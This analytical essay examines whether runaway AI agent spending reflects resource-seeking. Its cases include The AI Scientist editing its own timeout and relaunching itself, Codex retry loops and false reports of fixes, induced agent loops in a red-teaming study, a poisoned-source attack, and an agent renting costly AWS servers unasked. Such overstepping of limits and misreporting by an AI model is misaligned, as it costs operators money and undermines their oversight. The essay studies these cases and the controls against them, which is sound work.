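It works less well as a description of what the agent did, because it fits only if the agent knew the time limit was meant as a barrier. Lu and colleagues had also forgotten to create the results folder in one of the system's templates, so experiments failed when saving their results. In every successful run, the agent noticed the error and fixed it, which Lu and colleagues list among the "unexpected positive results from the lack of guardrails". The missing folder and the timeout look much the same to the agent. In both cases, a run stops, the agent receives an error message with a request to fix the code, and it removes whatever stopped the run. Nobody had told it that the time limit was deliberate and the missing folder was a mistake.

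Many timeouts are also just guesses. Someone picks a number that seems generous, and if a job turns out to need longer, raising the number is the right fix. An engineer who did this in a file they had been asked to edit wouldn't normally get into trouble, though a good one might mention it first.

The right fix depends on why the agent raised its time limit. If it did so because it hadn't been told that the limit mattered, a sentence in the prompt should mostly solve the problem. If it gives no weight to machine time, the sentence might make it more careful to avoid hitting the limit without making it use less machine time, and the operator needs a limit that the agent can't change. An experiment could run the same projects with and without a line such as "each run has two hours of machine time, and you may not change this", then count the edits to the limit. Nobody seems to have done this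 with The AI Scientist.

As models improve, they should misread prompts less often, so this type of confusion should become rarer. But a more capable agent that gives machine time no weight would be better at obtaining it. Dharna and colleagues have this second possibility in mind when they write that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current capabilities, and wonder what a more devious agent might try.

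### Which explanation fits each event

The three events look quite different from one another when compared with the table of predictions at the end of the previous section, although Mowshowitz treated them as one pattern.

The timeout edit is the only case in which the agent reached a limit and responded to it. An agent that had only misjudged the resources it needed would have stopped with the work unfinished, but this one exceeded the limit or tried to. According to the table, this behavior is expected if the agent gave no weight to machine time. It is also possible if the agent assumed it had permission, since its access let it change the limit.

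Lu and colleagues thought it significant that the agent didn't try to shorten the run. The agent's choice would support the unpriced explanation if a faster run would have given the same result. But the easiest way to shorten a training run is to train for fewer steps, which changes the experiment. Without knowing whether the code could have been made more efficient, we can't conclude much from the agent's choice.

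The size of the new limit is slightly more informative. An optimiser that gives no weight to time and isn't sure how long the run will take should prefer a limit of forty hours to one of four, because the longer limit makes another timeout less likely. Doubling the limit looks more like an ordinary engineer's guess. This is only weak evidence of assumed permission, because it comes from a single edit.

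The relaunch doesn't fit the unpriced explanation, because an endless chain of unfinished scripts doesn't help with any task. The agent apparently meant to start one more experiment and assumed it had permission because it thought this was part of the job. The endless repetition was a bug. In one respect the relaunch was worse than the timeout edit, because the prompt stated a maximum number of runs and the script could exceed it without the surrounding program counting the extra runs. But the agent doesn't seem to have noticed that the script would exceed the limit.

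Bugs were common. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent got only 20 of 52 ideas in language modeling through the experiment stage. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that five of twelve ideas failed because of coding errors, with the agent "often cycling through flawed versions of the same code". In one experiment that did run, the agent planned to compare four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout. An agent that makes mistakes like these could easily write a script that calls itself forever. These mistakes are weaker evidence about the timeout edit, since changing a 2 to a 4 takes very little skill.

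The checkpoints are the weakest evidence of the three. The printed prompt gave the agent no reason to limit its storage use, but that doesn't explain why it saved the extra copies, since Lu and colleagues mention no use for them. It is at least as plausible that the agent misjudged how much storage they would take. It may never have multiplied the size of a checkpoint by the number of steps. No one reports that the agent hit a limit, so there is also no response to a limit to examine.

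So only the timeout edit could count in favor of Russell's prediction, and it fits assumed permission at least as well.

### Later versions

In response, Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, with limits on storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, which it uses to search the literature. A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints early, and a container can also limit the number of processes. The timeout in the released code is outside the file that the agent edits, so if nostalgebraist is right about the earlier version, Sakana had already prevented the agent from changing the timeout that way by the time it published. These are all hard limits, which don't give the agent a reason to use less.

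*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the journal version of the work, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. It describes the original system, still with its timeout of 7,200 seconds, and a newer one that writes its own starting code. The newer system tries many variants of an experiment in parallel, each for at most an hour. If the code produces an error, the program marks that variant as buggy and stops work on it, though it may select the variant again later for debugging.

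The article's list of common failures includes underdeveloped ideas, incorrect code, duplicated figures and invented citations, but not extended timeouts, relaunches or runaway storage. Their absence is weak evidence that they stopped happening, because the list is about the quality of the research and the full analysis of failures is in the supplementary information.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of experiment variants the newer system ran per paper, and found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores when there were more of them. More compute therefore seems to keep helping, as Russell's prediction requires, over the range they tested, up to 30 variants. But the surrounding program now decides how much compute to use. Its designers made the last two of the four experiment stages end only when the allocated compute has run out, so the system uses its whole allocation in those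 stages.

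## Retry loops, agents answering each other, and sub-agents

The AI Scientist's relaunching script multiplied because of a bug, but an agent can also run up a large bill when all the code works as written. It may keep retrying an action that fails, keep exchanging replies with another agent, or start sub-agents that start more sub-agents. The bills can look like those of a system that uses as much compute as it can get. But Russell's prediction is about a system that keeps spending because more spending helps with its objective, so it matters whether the later spending achieved anything.

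### Why a failed action repeats

A failed tool call adds only a short request and an error message to the history that the model reads. If the history is 100,000 tokens long and the failed call adds 200, the model chooses its next action from text that is 99.8% the same as before. Unless the error message points to a different action, the same call is again a likely choice.

Models choose with some randomness, so the repetition isn't certain. If the call always fails and the agent repeats it with probability ρ each time, it makes 1/(1 − ρ) attempts on average before trying something else, or 10 attempts when ρ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The probability may also rise as the history fills up with copies of the same request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues on self-reinforcing loops that are hard for language models to escape. According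 to the paper, newer models have often overcome this, but reasoning models loop in other ways. It also cites Pipis and colleagues, who trace some of this looping to a model avoiding a correct action because it is harder.

The agent can also lose the record of its failures if the software compacts a long history and the summary leaves out the failed attempts. It then starts again as if it had never made them. Something like this may have happened to a Codex user whose post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.6*, describes 25,000 calls, 76 re-initialisations and no results in one session. The user suspected compaction, and thought that the program couldn't hold a stable context and that it kept retrying.

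An agent can also lose count of its failures by recording each one as a success. In *Codex has become almost unusable for me*, a post on the same forum, a user asked for a few small changes to a website and got a long series of fixes that didn't work. Each time, Codex confidently reported that it had found and corrected the problem, and only afterwards admitted that it hadn't. An agent that has recorded its last fix as a success will treat the next complaint as a new and probably easy job. Here the user was present and asked for the further fixes, but in an unattended loop the same mistake could continue for a long time.

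### When another attempt is worth its price

Write V for what success is worth to the operator, c for the price of one more attempt and p for the chance that this attempt succeeds. An agent that gives cost its proper weight retries only while

pV > c.

V normally stays the same during a loop, and c changes slowly as the history grows, so the agent stops soon enough only if repeated failure lowers p.

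Suppose an agent has to repair a broken record worth $100, and each attempt costs $3.33. It initially estimates a 90% chance that its tool can repair the record at all. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working if the tool can repair the record and always fails if it can't. By Bayes' rule, each failure therefore halves the odds that the record is repairable, which start at 9 to 1.

| Failures so far | Chance the record is repairable | Chance the next attempt works | Expected value of the next attempt |
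|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45% | $45.00 |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | $34.62 |
| 4 | 36% | 18% | $18.00 |
| 6 | 12% | 6.2% | $6.16 |
| 7 | 6.6% | 3.3% | $3.28 |

After seven failures, the agent has spent about $23 and should give up, because the next attempt is worth slightly less than it costs. The number of attempts worth making rises slowly with the value of the record, to 14 for a record worth $10,000 and 31 for one worth a billion dollars.

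An agent that knows less about its tool should keep trying for longer. Suppose it starts by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After k failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt works is 1/(k + 2), which falls much more slowly than in the table. The rule then becomes (k + 2)c < V, so the agent gives up once it has spent about as much as success would be worth. For the $100 record, that is after 29 attempts and about $97.

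How many times an agent retries should also depend on the error. If a server replies that it is busy, the same request may well work in a minute. But if a tool can't read a malformed record, sending the same record again will almost certainly fail, so the agent should stop after one or two failures.

An agent that treats c, the price missing from Russell's prediction, as zero but lowers p after failures still has a reason to prefer the action with the best chance of success. As p falls for one approach, another overtakes it, so the agent should keep trying new things. An agent that sends the same failing request thousands of times is therefore probably failing to lower p, rather than just treating c as zero, unless it has nothing else to try, and most agents can at least report the problem and ask a person.

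### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from an AI risk report by Mandiant, Google's security firm. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

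Alfred Churchill, who runs a company blog about agents, gives a fuller version in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). In his account, the agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger for a global financial services provider when it came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for an empty field). The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. Churchill attributes these details to the report by Mandiant and Google Cloud, but Help Net Security's article has none of them, so they are less well supported than the figures.

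If Churchill is right, this is a retry loop, and the stopping rule gives an idea of how far the agent overshot. The average call cost $3.33, the price used in the examples above. Even the patient agent, which starts with no idea how well its tool works, would make 15,000 attempts only if the correction were worth $50,000 or more. One damaged entry could conceivably be worth that much, but then someone would probably want to hear about the problem before the 15,000th attempt.

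However, a model rereading its history after each failure can't fully explain these figures. More than 15,000 calls in an hour is over four a second, and a model usually takes several seconds to answer. At $5 per million input tokens, $3.33 per call would buy about 670,000 tokens, an enormous amount to read several times a second. More likely, the agent made many calls in parallel, or the calls went to some other costly service. In either case, part of the fault may lie in ordinary code around the model, such as a function that automatically resends failed requests, and programs without any AI can have the same fault.

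Churchill thinks the agent was doing what its builders designed it to do when it kept trying to complete the task. This reading would bring the case closer to Russell's prediction, but it needs evidence that the attempts differed or got closer to a correction. Neither account describes any progress on the ledger.

### Albergotti's $5 recharges

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes a smaller case of his own. He came home from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI was repeatedly charging him $5, on some days more than 20 times. A software glitch had erased all of his Codex chats about a month earlier, and he had reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data over and over on a home computer that he could barely reach from abroad. The roughly 100 recharges came to just under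 $500, and OpenAI gave him no refund.

A prepaid balance of $5 would have capped spending at $5, but the account recharged automatically and Albergotti had set no maximum on the recharges. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this amounts to letting the balance fall below zero, as far as the limit on the user's card.

Each review presumably finished before the agent started another, so this wasn't strictly a retry loop, and Albergotti mentions no failing tool. The agent resembles Bostrom's, which loses nothing by checking and always sees some value in checking again. The comparison would be stronger if later reviews had looked at the data in new ways or found errors that earlier ones had missed, but Albergotti reports neither.

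When Albergotti asked Codex what had gone wrong, it replied that the agent had taken the project's prompt "too literally". Codex had written that prompt itself. The explanation is plausible, because a prompt that asks for continual review gives an agent following it no point at which to stop. But Codex gave this explanation after the run, and models can produce a plausible explanation whether or not they have the relevant logs. Albergotti's account is therefore good evidence of the bill and the repetition, but weaker evidence of the cause.

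### Two agents answering each other

In a conversation loop, two agents can keep answering each other indefinitely without any action failing. Each agent finishes its work and sends a reply, which ends its own run and starts a new run of the other agent. A limit on the number of turns per run doesn't stop the loop, because each run is short.

Shapira and colleagues set up such a loop on purpose, as part of a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a command line. The idea for the loop came from a false alarm. Two agents had been writing back and forth until their owner panicked and took one down, but a user turned out to have been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

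A researcher who wasn't the agents' owner then tried four times to start a real loop. In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.

In the second, the researcher arranged the task so that every check would change the file that Ash was checking. Ash avoided an endless conversation by writing two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed "resource waste" among the problems, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that would scale better.

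In the third attempt, Ash was asked to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes, it realized its mistake and ended the conversation.

Only the fourth attempt produced a long loop. The researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with a comment and a new question. The agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

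At $5 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 30 cents. The real cost may have been higher if the figure counts only the messages. If there were 300 messages of 200 tokens each, and the agents reread the whole conversation before every reply, they would read about 9 million tokens in total. That would cost $45 without caching, which is still only $5 a day. The experiment is useful as evidence that neither agent ended the exchange, but not as an example of a large bill.

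The exchange isn't strong evidence that the agents were seeking resources either. They were following an instruction to answer every message with a question, which has no natural end. They were wrong to assume they could use the owner's tokens on a stranger's request, but that is a different fault from seeking more compute. Shapira and colleagues were also surprised by how rarely their agents used the scheduling features that would have let them work unattended. The agents usually asked a person for detailed instructions instead. Those features were buggy for part of the study, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that the agents would take whatever resources they could.

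Progress over the nine days is harder to judge than in the retry cases. Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a reusable skill. Their later messages therefore built on the earlier ones, as they would in optimisation. But nobody had asked for a protocol, so there was no task for it to advance. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents may use resources for unintended tasks even without an attacker.

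### The $47,000 conversation

The best-known conversation loop reportedly cost $47,000 over 11 days in 2025. RapidFlow Automation's newsletter *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy and lists his article on the website Towards AI as the original account. In its version, two of a team's four agents got stuck. The analyser asked the verifier for clarification, the verifier sent back instructions, the analyser expanded its work and asked for confirmation, and the verifier asked for more changes.

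*How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) says that all four agents entered "an infinite retry loop", which differs from the other account in both the number of agents and the mechanism. The post also advertises a tool for enforcing budgets, so Carpenter gains from a frightening example.

The newsletter's figures are inconsistent. Its weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 cover four weeks instead of 11 days and add up to $25,658. They also grow too fast for one conversation. If two agents exchange messages at a steady rate and reread the whole conversation each time, the total cost grows with the square of the time, so the fourth week costs about seven times as much as the first. In the newsletter, it costs 145 times as much. Growth that fast would require new loops to keep starting, perhaps one for each new user request.

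The bill is still possible. It averages $178 an hour, about what two agents would spend if they took turns every 20 seconds and read 200,000 uncached tokens each time at $5 per million. Only the team's logs or invoice could show how many agents were involved and what they were doing, and the retellings reproduce neither, so the case can't support any conclusion about why agents overspend.

In the newsletter's version, one agent was checking another's work, which would matter if a first-hand record confirmed it. This is a sensible technique, and the first few rounds often improve the result. Comparing the analysis after round 5 with the analysis after round 500 would show whether the two agents were still making it slightly better, roughly as Russell predicts of an optimiser with free tokens, or were stuck and only making it longer.

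### How sub-agents multiply

Retry loops and conversations add one step at a time. Sub-agents can multiply. If every agent starts b sub-agents, and they do the same down to a depth of d, the number at each level is b times the number above it. The total, including the first agent, is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 5:

| Depth | Agents at this level | Agents in total |
|---|---|---|
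| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 |

Most of the agents are always at the lowest level, so adding a level costs about four times as much as running all the levels above it.

In practice, the number of sub-agents each agent starts varies. If the average is m and there is no limit on depth, the expected total number of agents is 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1, the same formula as for retries. That is 10 agents at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. When m is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. If agents delegate slightly more, a modest group can therefore become one that grows until something stops it, even though no single agent does much that looks excessive.

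The history that each sub-agent receives adds to the cost. A Codex user's forum post, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, explains that a sub-agent in Codex starts with its parent's full history by default, and that no setting changes this. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the 155 sub-agents in the example would read 15.5 million tokens before doing any work. This would cost $77.50 at $5 per million tokens, or $7.75 if all of them came from the cache. The user wrote instructions asking the agent to pass on less history, but nothing enforces them.

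The same user set a hard limit of two sub-agents running at once. This slows the spending, but an agent can still run hundreds of sub-agents, two at a time. Limiting the total requires counting all the sub-agents or giving them a shared budget. Until August 2026, Codex had no shared budget. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that each thread called the model independently and nothing added up their use. Test versions released that month introduced a shared ledger that can stop the work when the budget runs out.

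Sometimes the material an agent reads causes the branching. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports on a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent read a poisoned source that kept returning more "related topics" to investigate. The agent was following its instructions, which were to look into related items. Without limits on depth or calls, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With such limits and an automatic cut-out, it made one call at a simulated cost of two cents. Forcepoint chose both the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call, so the $10 is weak evidence of real costs, and the company hasn't seen this attack in the wild.

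### When more agents help

Spending on branching is easier to justify than spending on the other two mechanisms. Suppose several sub-agents attempt the same task independently, each with a 50% chance of success, at $2 each for a task worth $100. The first adds $50 of expected value, the fifth $3.13 and the sixth $1.56, so a cost-sensitive agent starts five. More can be worthwhile if the job divides into separate parts, because each sub-agent then does different work.

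In *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, Vaughan (2026) estimates that a standard Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, while a session with four sub-agents in Ultra, a mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that uses sub-agents heavily, uses 300,000 to 900,000. He calls this a 6–12x multiplier, although both ends of his ranges give a factor of six. A sixfold increase is about what one would expect from five agents, the main agent plus four sub-agents, if they also have to share instructions and results.

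A large number of sub-agents isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong, because some users get a result they value. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, had asked Claude Fable 5 to build a game about raccoons that carry out heists, and then gave the same prompt to Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode. He reports in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* that the second attempt produced "a much better game". This is one person's judgment of one game, and the two attempts used different models, so the improvement may not come from the sub-agents. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same prompt with and without sub-agents would be a better test.

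### The claim of 826 child tasks

Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, on the site Auton AI News, that on July 10, 2026, a user asked Codex to check the interface of a product module. The agent reportedly started 826 child tasks, switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode, and extended its work to server infrastructure, login systems, audits and release work. The user had set no spending cap, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

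The number of tasks is believable. An agent that starts nine sub-agents, each of which starts nine more, down to a depth of three, has 819 descendants. The date also fits, since Codex didn't yet have its shared budget.

The cost is much less certain, because it is an estimate and Cross cites no invoice. One group of 104 child tasks reportedly logged 147.9 billion tokens on the user's machine, or 1.4 billion per task. A task that read 400,000 tokens on every turn would need about 3,600 turns to reach that, so the counters may have counted some tokens more than once. The user in *GPT-5.6* made a related mistake with similar logs, first describing 9.31 billion tokens as billed and then finding that 97.9% of them were replayed cached context. If the same proportion applied to the group of 104 tasks, that group alone would cost about $88,000 at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5, more than the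 $78,000 estimated for all 826 tasks. OpenAI's prices may differ, but a reader can't reconstruct the estimate from the figures Cross gives.

Cross also writes that the agent deleted most of its own logs. Their absence doesn't show what removed them, and a software glitch seems at least as likely, since Albergotti lost all of his Codex chats to one at around the same time. The missing logs also weaken Cross's suggestion that the agent took the prompt as permission to do whatever it judged necessary, because the reasoning that would confirm this is gone. Without a first-hand account from the user, the case shows little more than that nothing in Codex at the time would have prevented such a run.

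If the story is accurate, this case is the least like a loop of the large ones. The child tasks apparently took on different kinds of work, which could mean that an agent kept finding ways to improve the product. All 826 tasks could equally have come from misunderstanding a request to check an interface. The user's code would help show which happened, since useful work should have left changes worth keeping, but Cross lists only the areas the tasks spread into and doesn't mention any finished work.

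## Cloud bills and the delay in billing controls

In May 2026, an agent assigned to index a hobbyist network rented a group of large Amazon servers, and about a day later its operator found a $6,531.30 charge. Members of the network watched and talked to the agent throughout, so this incident is better documented than the $47,000 conversation or the 826 child tasks.

### An agent asks to join DN42

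*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account with chat logs. DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the routing techniques that internet providers use. They connect their machines, mostly small rented servers, through VPNs (private links over the ordinary internet). On 9 May, a user called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site that holds DN42's registry. The message came from "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. The agent asked an administrator to write the registration entries because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in git repositories. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its Amazon Web Services (AWS) key would expire.

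Members told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission to write code. The owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance that draws on Lan Tian's post. Later that day, the agent submitted a proposal to scan a block of about 10³⁶ addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second (Gbps).

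Scanning means sending short messages to many addresses to see which ones answer. Many DN42 members don't object to it. Lan Tian explains that people usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The agent's rate was far too high for a network of small servers.

For this work, the agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection. It added load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, and Lambda functions, short programs that AWS runs on demand. InfoQ reports that it then repeatedly reapplied its CloudFormation template, a file listing the resources that AWS should create. The agent ended up with duplicate resources. Applying a template to an existing stack, the set of resources created from it, updates that stack, but applying it under a new name creates a complete second set.

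One member suspected a scam on the first day, because the message didn't read like an agent's and the talk of deadlines and AWS seemed odd. The next day, someone claiming to be the operator emailed the mailing list asking for cryptocurrency donations to cover the bill. The request fits that suspicion, but the operator later reported that AWS had cut the bill to $1,894, which a scammer would have had little reason to mention. The story is plausible, though the amounts seem to come from someone who was asking for money.

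### How much of the bill the five machines explain

Vantage's *m8gd.12xlarge*, a page on a cloud price site, lists $2.768 an hour for a machine very similar to the agent's, with the same number of processors and the same network speed. Five of these cost $13.84 an hour, or $332 a day. This price may be slightly too high, because the listed machine has extra storage, or too low, because it is a starting price and prices vary by region. Vantage's *m8gn.12xlarge* lists $3.492 an hour for a version with a faster connection. Five of those cost $419 a day, which is a rough upper estimate. The five machines in the agent's plan therefore account for only 5% or 6% of the bill.

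Duplicates and other charges account for the remaining $6,100 to $6,200. How much of this the duplicates explain depends on how many there were:

| Machines running for 24 hours | Cost at $2.768 an hour | Cost at $3.492 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one stack) | $332 | $419 |
| 30 (six stacks) | $1,993 | $2,514 |
| 100 (twenty stacks) | $6,643 | $8,381 |

Machine charges alone could account for the whole bill if 16 to 20 stacks ran all day. A DN42 member who refused to donate mentioned "30 aws servers", which would account for between 31% and 38% of it. Thirty machines at the lower price would also cost close to the reduced bill of $1,894, but this may be a coincidence.

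Outgoing traffic is the most likely source of any large remainder. At an illustrative 9 cents per gigabyte, sending data at 100 Gbps costs $4,050 an hour, so $6,531 would pay for only about 97 minutes. The agent therefore can't have sent traffic at its planned rate for long. It had probably never scanned DN42, and the expensive machines mostly sat idle, because the operator was still asking members to accept the agent's registration when they stopped it.

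Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month, or about 0.7 cents an hour, could have done the job. The agent's plan to use five large machines was about 2,000 times as expensive. The actual bill averaged $272 an hour, about 20 times as much as the plan. Because these factors multiply, either mistake alone would have cost far less. Twenty copies of the $5 server would have cost about $3.30 for the day. The five large machines without any copies would have cost $332 for the day, or about $2,300 if the agent had left them running until a deadline a week away.

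### The agent's reasons for the capacity

The agent told DN42 that its infrastructure would let it "complete intensive hourly scans in minimal time" and so remain "unobtrusive". It also planned for "redundancy and fail-over capacity", or spare machines that take over if others fail.

The speed wouldn't have helped. At 64 bytes per probe, 100 Gbps is enough for 195 million probes a second, and scanning the block of 10³⁶ addresses would still take about 2 × 10²⁰ years. Members asked the agent to work out the time needed, and its answer apparently included a part headed "What I actually scan", so it may have had a much smaller target in mind. But a smaller target needs less capacity. If the agent tried 1,000 ports (numbered entry points for different services) on each of 100,000 addresses, it would send 100 million probes. That would take about nine minutes at 100 megabits per second (Mbps)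 and half a second at 100 Gbps. Saving those nine minutes would make almost no difference to an index that the agent refreshes every hour.

The extra speed could also have made the results worse. Traffic enters DN42 through links to other members, many of whose servers have connections of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps. Traffic beyond the capacity of those links is lost, so a machine might seem not to exist because a probe to it never arrived. A flood of this size is also very obtrusive, as Lan Tian pointed out. Optimising the scan for this network would have meant staying well below 100 Gbps even if bandwidth were free.

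Redundancy is generally a more sensible reason, as Armstrong's variance argument suggests, but if an hourly scan of a hobby network fails, the agent can run it again an hour later. The phrase would suit a plan for a company's online shop, and the agent may have copied a standard design for commercial services without checking whether this job needed one.

These explanations deserve limited weight because the agent gave them while trying to persuade people to accept its registration. It may have been justifying a choice it had already made.

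### Extra work from the network's members

Members deliberately added to the agent's wasted spending. After it revealed its plan, they reached what Lan Tian calls "a silent consensus" to waste its tokens and its AWS money. They had it calculate scanning times and devise an opt-out procedure, and it built a website listing the members' "happiness levels". One section of Lan Tian's post is titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data that leaves Amazon's network). One member sent the agent to a tarpit, a site full of generated nonsense that wastes the time of any AI reading it. The agent reported that the page contained only random words and no useful feedback.

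It's hard to estimate how much the members added to the AWS bill. Extra tokens would appear on it only if the agent's model ran through AWS. Traffic would appear, but at 9 cents per gigabyte the members would have had to get the agent to send 11 terabytes to add $1,000. They may have added more through delay, because the machines were already running and each hour that members kept the agent talking cost its operator $272 on average.

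The members did not influence the choice of five machines, which the agent had proposed before they agreed to waste its money. They may have caused some of the duplicates, since the agent revised parts of its plan in response to their comments and could have reapplied the template each time. If so, that part of the bill is evidence of how easily strangers can make an agent spend its owner's money, as happened with Ash in the study by Shapira and colleagues, rather than of how much the agent would spend if left alone.

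### The oversized plan and the accidental copies

The choice of machines fits an agent that gave little weight to money. According to the earlier table of predictions, such an agent has no reason to prefer a cheaper route to the same result, and a cheaper route existed even to 100 Gbps. The m8gn.12xlarge has a 150 Gbps connection, more bandwidth than the agent's five machines combined, for about a quarter of their price. Two would have provided a spare and still cost half as much. An agent that misjudged cost might also have missed this option if it didn't know the prices. But even without the prices, it should have known that a small server is cheaper than five machines with 48 processors each.

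The agent's messages are better evidence. It repeatedly reminded members that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour", so it had at least noticed that waiting cost money, although it may not have known how much. If it had given weight to this, it would have switched the machines off and restarted them from its template once it had a connection. Instead, it used the cost as a reason for other people to hurry. The reminder may have been only a stock phrase, in which case the agent may not have connected it with anything it could do itself.

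The agent also seems to have assumed that it had permission to spend. It wouldn't write code in a git repository without its owner's approval, and when members told it to ask, it did. But it rented the servers without asking. Nothing suggests that its instructions mentioned spending, and its key gave it full access to AWS. It may have treated any action that nobody had forbidden as approved, which would explain why it was careful about git but not about money.

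It's harder to argue that the agent pushed spending to an extreme value. Its machines weren't the "maximum-specification infrastructure" that *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* describes. Vantage lists a machine in the related family with 192 processors, four times as many as each of the agent's. The blog post also claims that models choose the most expensive defensible reading of a goal every time because training optimises for this, but it gives no evidence about training. DN42's experience doesn't suggest that this happens every time, either. Another agent had applied about two months earlier with a correct registration. Its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, but Lan Tian doesn't mention any excessive infrastructure.

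The duplicates need a different explanation, because extra stacks couldn't help an agent that hadn't yet connected to the network. It would have had no reason to create them even if they were free. Redundancy might justify a second stack but hardly a twentieth. The agent's proposal described five machines, which suggests that it didn't know how many it was running. This looks like misjudged cost, as with the script in The AI Scientist that kept relaunching itself. If listing the running machines in the prompt had prevented the duplicates, that would support this explanation. The list probably wouldn't have changed the choice of five large machines, which the agent made knowingly.

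So the larger part of the bill probably came from a mistake that has little to do with Russell's prediction. The original plan fits its premise better, because the agent seems to have given money very little weight. But the extra capacity didn't improve the scan, so the prediction applies only if the agent wrongly believed it would.

### Why the billing controls missed it

AWS records customers' actions much faster than their charges. When an agent starts a machine, CloudTrail, the AWS log of account activity, records the request within minutes. The cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in Cost Explorer, the AWS tool for viewing charges. Such delays occur partly because a request to start a machine specifies its type but not how long it will run, so AWS can calculate the cost only after the machine has been used.

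AWS Budgets, the service that warns customers about spending, relies on the same delayed data. It can also respond automatically, for example by blocking further use, but only once the data arrives. A budget therefore works reasonably well for a forgotten server that costs $10 a day, but an agent that spends quickly may use up the money before the budget triggers a warning or a block.

The amount at risk, or exposure, is the rate of spending multiplied by the time before someone or something detects and stops it:

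exposure = spending rate × detection delay.

At $272 an hour, a 24-hour delay allows about $6,500 in charges, which is essentially the DN42 bill. At $50,000 an hour, roughly the pace of the accounting agent that Mandiant described, the same delay allows $1.2 million. That agent's loop lasted less than an hour, so a warning a day later would have come too late to reduce the bill.

Setting a lower budget helps little, because the bill when an alert arrives is the alert threshold plus whatever the agent spent during the billing delay. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* recommends a $50 alarm so that the operator finds out "before the bill is $6,531". At $272 an hour, the agent would pass $50 after 11 minutes, but with a full day's delay the alarm would arrive when the bill was about $6,580. With a $500 threshold, the bill would be about $7,030. The post also suggests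 a program that checks the bill every hour, but each check may read figures from the day before.

The formula assumes a constant spending rate, but an agent that keeps adding stacks spends faster and faster. If the DN42 agent's rate had risen steadily from zero, it would have spent about $11 in the first hour and $1,630 by the end of the twelfth, then another $4,900 in the remaining twelve. With spending that grows this way, halving the delay cuts the exposure by three quarters.

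### Controls compared by when they act

An alert on CloudTrail events reduces the delay from a day to minutes. If the DN42 agent had triggered a warning whenever it started a large machine or created a stack, the first warnings would have arrived before most of the duplicates, unless it created them all at once. But somebody still has to act on the alert, and if the only person who can is asleep for eight hours, the delay costs about $2,200 at $272 an hour.

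| Control | When it acts | Exposure at $272 an hour | Exposure at $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | Up to 24 hours after the spending | About $6,500 | $1.2 million |
| Event alert with an automatic stop | About 5 minutes after the event | $23 | $4,170 |
| Event alert that waits 8 hours for a person | When the person responds | About $2,200 | $400,000 |
| Limit on machine types | Before a forbidden machine starts | Nothing for forbidden machines | No effect if the charges come from a paid API |
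| Prepaid credit | When the balance runs out | The balance | The balance |

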